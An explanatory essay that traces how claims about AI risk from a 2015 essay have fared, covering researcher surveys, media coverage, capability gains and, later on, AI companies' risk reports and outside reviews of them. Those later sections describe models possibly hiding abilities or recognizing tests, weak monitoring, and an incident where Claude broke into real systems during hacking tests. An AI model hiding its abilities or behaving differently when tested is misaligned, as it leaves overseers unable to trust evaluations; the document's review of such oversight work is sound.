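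Alexander replied with his own list. He included only prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. He named ten people besides Turing and Good, who were both long dead.

| Researcher | Field or position | View in the passages Alexander quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; textbook author | Capable machines with the wrong values could end the human species |
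| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Self-improving machines are inevitable and "incredibly dangerous" |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics, formerly Carnegie Mellon | Robots will surpass people by 2050 and are our heirs, which he welcomes |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | A superintelligence would have something close to absolute power, so people should prepare |
| Steve Omohundro | Formerly University of Illinois | Advanced systems will have basic drives that people must understand first |
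| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London | Both an existential threat and an existential opportunity |
| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University | A singularity may come this century, not necessarily with an intelligence explosion |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | University of Lugano | An explosion within decades if trends continue; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta; reinforcement learning | Future AIs "will not be under our control", so society needs to prepare |
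| Andrew Davison | Robot vision, Imperial College London | Superhuman AI perhaps within 20 to 30 years; offers little opinion on the results |

The "and/or" matters because Moravec looked forward to the machines and Davison mostly expected them. About six of the ten plainly warned of danger, and the evidence for Shanahan is Amazon's description of a book that was not yet out. Still, Russell alone is enough to disprove the claim that no real AI researcher was worried.

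The list cannot show how common the worry was, because Alexander chose people for their opinions, much as he accused the journalists of doing. Surveys are better evidence. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* responded to the "buzzing" in the media by citing top-cited AI scientists' answers to a survey, apparently Müller and Bostrom's. On average, those scientists gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 8%. That figure rests on very few replies, but it does not fit a headline saying that researchers know better.

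One of Alexander's commenters, Harald K, raised the problem that people's beliefs influence which field they enter. An unreasonable number of astrophysicists believe in life on Mars, he wrote, probably because people who are hopeful about it are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander answered that people who dismiss the worried researchers as biased and the worried outsiders as ignorant have ruled out trusting anyone. Another reader correctly pointed out that both groups could be unreliable, for different reasons. But the skeptics also had something at stake. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Researchers who remembered the funding cuts had a reason to play down dramatic claims, whether or not the claims were right.

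Alexander also argued that the two sides were closer than the articles suggested. He agreed with the skeptics' two recurring points, that nobody was near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be foolish. LeCun, perhaps the most vocal skeptic, thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, but wanted ethics panels like those biologists set up before genetic engineering came into wide use. Horvitz told NPR that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth the time and effort to be proactive. Alexander thought the real dispute was about when to start preparing, which depended mostly on whether AI might improve too fast for people to deal with the problem when it arrived.

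In his 2015 post "AI Researchers on AI Risk", Scott Alexander probably understated the disagreement between skeptics and people worried about AI. He wrote that both sides wanted "a couple of bright people" to start work without any panic. But even if both thought the risk deserved some attention, they could disagree greatly about how much. Musk had put up $10 million and wanted governments to start regulating AI, while LeCun described the singularity as so distant that "we can write science fiction about it".

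### The end of the year, and the essay's influence

The New Yorker published a long profile of Bostrom on 23 November. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) states the common view more bluntly than Ford did, writing that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence". This describes who the skeptics were and could be true even if many people in AI were worried, but a hurried reader could easily take it to describe what AI researchers thought. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Jaron Lanier denied that there was a debate at all because he thought the worried side was practicing a religion. Khatchadourian notes that AI could barely guide a robot to open a door, using this as evidence of how weak the technology was, as Ford had used his example of cats.

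According to Khatchadourian, the argument was poor because it had taken place on blogs and in the popular press instead of peer-reviewed journals, so both sides appeared in caricature. His profile is much fairer, though it also mentions Bostrom's fourteen lamps and the vegetable smoothie he drinks for lunch.

The Washington Post's "The A.I. Anxiety" followed in the last week of December. In Slashdot's *The AI Anxiety*, some readers thought human intelligence was the more pressing worry. The Observer called 2015 the year that "robot panic peaked". According to e-flux's *Is panic over robots and artificial intelligence justified?*, the Observer asked computer experts about both robots that take jobs and robots that enslave people. Fortune had combined the same two questions in March, and they were still combined at the end of the year.

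There is no good evidence that Ford's essay shaped this coverage. *Popular Science* had framed the debate as outsiders against researchers weeks earlier, and fear of AI had been growing in the news for much longer. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), researchers tagged paragraphs that expressed hopes or concerns about AI and counted the articles that contained them each year. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control had grown to more than three times its 1980s level. One of the paper's examples is a report about computer scientists who were themselves "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI.

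The evidence of influence is stronger for Hawking and Musk. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) tracks prestigious commentators' warnings in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traces their effect on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos considers the commentators' knowledge of AI questionable and finds that experts were largely absent from the debate. The finding about experts is too strong for the magazines of 2015, which quoted many AI researchers. But Popular Science, Fortune and Naam all quoted them in response to Gates, Hawking and Musk, so the famous outsiders had chosen the subject.

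## How the essay's claims have fared, 2016 to 2026

MIT Technology Review returned to the argument in September 2016 with an article by Oren Etzioni, who still ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Bostrom had cited surveys of researchers, so Etzioni arranged his own. In March 2016, the main American association for AI research sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are veteran researchers. The question quoted Bostrom's description of superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied.

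| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two groups together and, as BioEdge reported, concluded that for 92% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

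Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in November that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. So few in that group replied that "more than half" could mean 15 people, but Etzioni had no comparable figure. Russell had also answered Etzioni's survey and had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worriers as someone who saw no threat.

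The two surveys were consistent about dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought an even chance of human-level machines was more than 25 years away, so most people would put superintelligence later than that. Dafoe and Russell added that nobody would ignore climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years off. They suggested that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That overstates the survey's result in the other direction, since a fellow who picked a date may have thought superintelligence only likely.

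Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and on the remaining differences he wrote that "time will tell". Those differences are still largely unresolved. The fellows were right to avoid the ten-year option, which expired in March 2026 without a machine that met the definition, and the next cutoff is 2041.

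Inverse quotes Etzioni as calling malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. He argued that it was not urgent because AI systems routinely failed an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 Aristo, a program from his own institute, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice part of such a test. In 2020 he described in MIT Technology Review what would count as warning signs, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems. This improved on the survey because it committed him in advance to evidence that could change his mind.

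In December 2017, MIT Technology Review published "The Great AI Paradox", a skeptical essay by another of its writers. Bergstein (2017) described AI as "still in its infancy" and argued that programs found patterns in data without understanding anything. The computer that won at Go did not know it was playing Go, and Alexa would try to book a table for two at the Mayo Clinic if asked. He borrowed a test from the computer scientist Hector Levesque: how would a crocodile do in the steeplechase? A person knows that crocodiles cannot jump hedges, but a program that searched all the world's text for "crocodile" and "steeplechase" together would find nothing, and might guess the right answer without knowing why. Bergstein saw "no clear path" to giving machines common sense, which is almost exactly what Ford had written.

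He also made fun of a story by Max Tegmark in which an AI called Prometheus learns about the world by reading much of the web and is especially good at programming other AI systems. Bergstein wondered what it would come to believe after reading all of Twitter. Large language models have since learned mainly from text on the web, and programming has become one of their best skills. The later parts of Tegmark's story, such as the secret robot factories in uranium mines, have not come true.

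Bergstein compared the danger to an asteroid strike. It's good that NASA keeps watch, he wrote, but since no known asteroid is on course to hit us, we have more pressing problems, such as biased lending software and automated cyberattacks. Those problems were real and have not gone away. The comparison is weaker, because astronomers can calculate where a known asteroid will be decades from now and nobody could do the same for AI. Another difference is that large companies were paying to develop more advanced AI.

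The magazine was still publishing skeptics in October 2025, when it ran Will Douglas Heaven's *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for general-purpose AI. The comparison to a conspiracy theory may help explain why people believe in such machines, but whether anyone can build one is a separate question.

### Cats, cars and assistants

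Ford's remark that neural networks were much worse than a child at spotting cats needed qualifying almost at once. In February 2015, the month his essay appeared, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, which reported results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A program makes five guesses from 1,000 categories for each photograph and fails if none is right. Their system failed on 4.94% of the photographs, compared with a reported 5.1% for humans.

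That human figure came from one researcher, who had first practiced on several hundred images. The test's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which a program can memorize but most people cannot tell apart. Kaiming He and his colleagues warned that their result did not mean machines saw better than people in general, since their system still made mistakes on objects that any person would recognize. The test also did not measure whether a program could do what a child can, such as naming a cat in a picture book when it is upside down or half hidden behind a sofa.

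Ford was also right that machines needed far more examples than children to learn. The Microsoft system had trained on about 1.2 million labeled photographs from ImageNet, roughly 1,200 for each category, while a child may need only a few cats to learn what a cat is. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that could sort the ImageNet photographs about as well as a well-known older network without having trained on any of the labeled examples. CLIP avoided the need for labeled examples of each new category by using far more examples overall: 400 million images with captions, over 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet provides. Machines can apparently become very capable while learning much less efficiently than children, so the inefficiency Ford noticed was poor evidence about how far off capable machines were.

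His remark about Google's cars has fared differently. The project became Waymo, which now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

The same month, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of the company's cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. An unfamiliar situation had thrown off the cars, as Ford described. This is consistent with the crash figures, because a car can be much safer than a person over millions of ordinary miles and still do something on a closed freeway that almost no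 person would do. Companies now sell rides in cars that still have this weakness, which Ford's readers could reasonably have assumed someone would have to fix first.

Siri is the easiest of his examples to judge. In 2015 an assistant could set an alarm or look up the weather, but it failed at slightly unusual requests. The best models of late 2026 write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on websites with little help. People can now reasonably argue about whether these models count as general-purpose AI. They learn from experience less flexibly than people do, and they still make strange mistakes.

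Ford wrote that nobody had a clear path to such a system, which seems fair as a description of February 2015. But Bergstein repeated the point in December 2017, six months after researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hardly anyone recognized it then as a path to general-purpose AI, and developing it into today's models also took enormous computing power and several more years. This is a better example of experts missing a path than Russell's story about Rutherford, because the missing idea was already in print. When experts can't see a path, the reason may be the limits of their own view as much as the distance left to cover.

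The essay's most dramatic idea was that an AI might rewrite its own software to make itself smarter. AI companies now use their models to do AI research, which is a slower and more supervised version of this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several complaints against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, including that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Anthropic estimated that figure for August 2026 using ratings by its own models, and its figure for February was under 1%. People still supervise the work, and the system still seems short of what Bostrom calls the crossover point, where an AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do. But the share of tasks an AI leads is only a rough guide to its share of the effort behind each improvement.

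In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's rules. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

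### What the companies did about the risks

Ford wanted the companies investing in AI to work out what could go wrong and how to avoid it. Several now spend a good deal of effort on this. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on aims of their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

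METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that in the 186-page August report, the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it had failed to notice earlier.

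Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its case about misalignment. Among them are that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, one of which is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. This limitation of the tests is close to the treacherous turn, which Bostrom offered as a thought experiment in 2014.

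Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or to its success in training models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples in the unpublished internal version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

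Ford told civilians that the machines were too weak to lose sleep over. METR's reviewers thought the risk was low for much the same reason, although the machines they had in mind were vastly more capable than Siri. That reassurance stops being valid as the machines improve. The companies' preparations were supposed to provide a more lasting reason for confidence, but the reviewers did not find one.

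The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to its employees', and that other evaluators included SecureBio and Accenture. More access should improve reviews, but it helps the public less when the company can black out the evidence, as it did in November.

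Preparing records for outside reviewers can expose problems before the reviewers read anything, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests of its hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the connection was live. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when staff were gathering records to share with the outside group METR. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

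Claude had been told that the targets were not real, so the break-ins are weak evidence that it wanted to escape or do harm. They are better evidence of how the people in charge respond to problems. Jeff Hawkins had assumed in 2015 that people could change direction when a new threat appeared, but a careful company took seven months to notice one of its own accidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from the letter.

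Ford's plan left the preparation to the companies. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, publicly listed things Anthropic had done that did not fit its warnings, including agreeing to buy $500 billion worth of computing and dropping its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show its models were safe enough. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered publicly that dropping the promise gave Anthropic necessary flexibility and that other safety measures had cost it a great deal. He also argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier. This may be true, but it gives every safety-minded company a reason to keep up with the race, and it is hard to say what evidence would persuade such a company to stop. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had made real sacrifices and built a relatively strong safety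 culture, but that the culture was still inadequate.

### Expert opinion after 2015

The 2015 picture of worried outsiders and relaxed researchers became much harder to defend in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers most responsible for modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio had doubted in 2015 that an intelligence explosion was likely. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, still disagreed, telling the BBC that people who expected AI to take over the world were projecting human nature onto machines, as Pinker had said eight years before.

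Two surveys by the same team give a better idea of what most researchers think than a list of signatures or Scott Alexander's list can. In the summer of 2022, the combined forecast of 738 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047 in a survey of 2,778 researchers. The second survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, which may account for some of the change. Still, 2047 is slightly earlier than the 2050 date Müller and Bostrom got from the most-cited researchers, who were asked when machines would match a typical worker, a much easier target.

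Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objecting that the survey left out conferences devoted to AI and ethics. People who attend those conferences might well have ranked the dangers differently.

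When another group of researchers later asked AI scientists, in an open question, what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. The two surveys sampled different groups, but their results also conflict less than they seem to, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in several decades and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs this year. Journalists could honestly report from the first survey that many experts fear extinction, and from the second that hardly any do.
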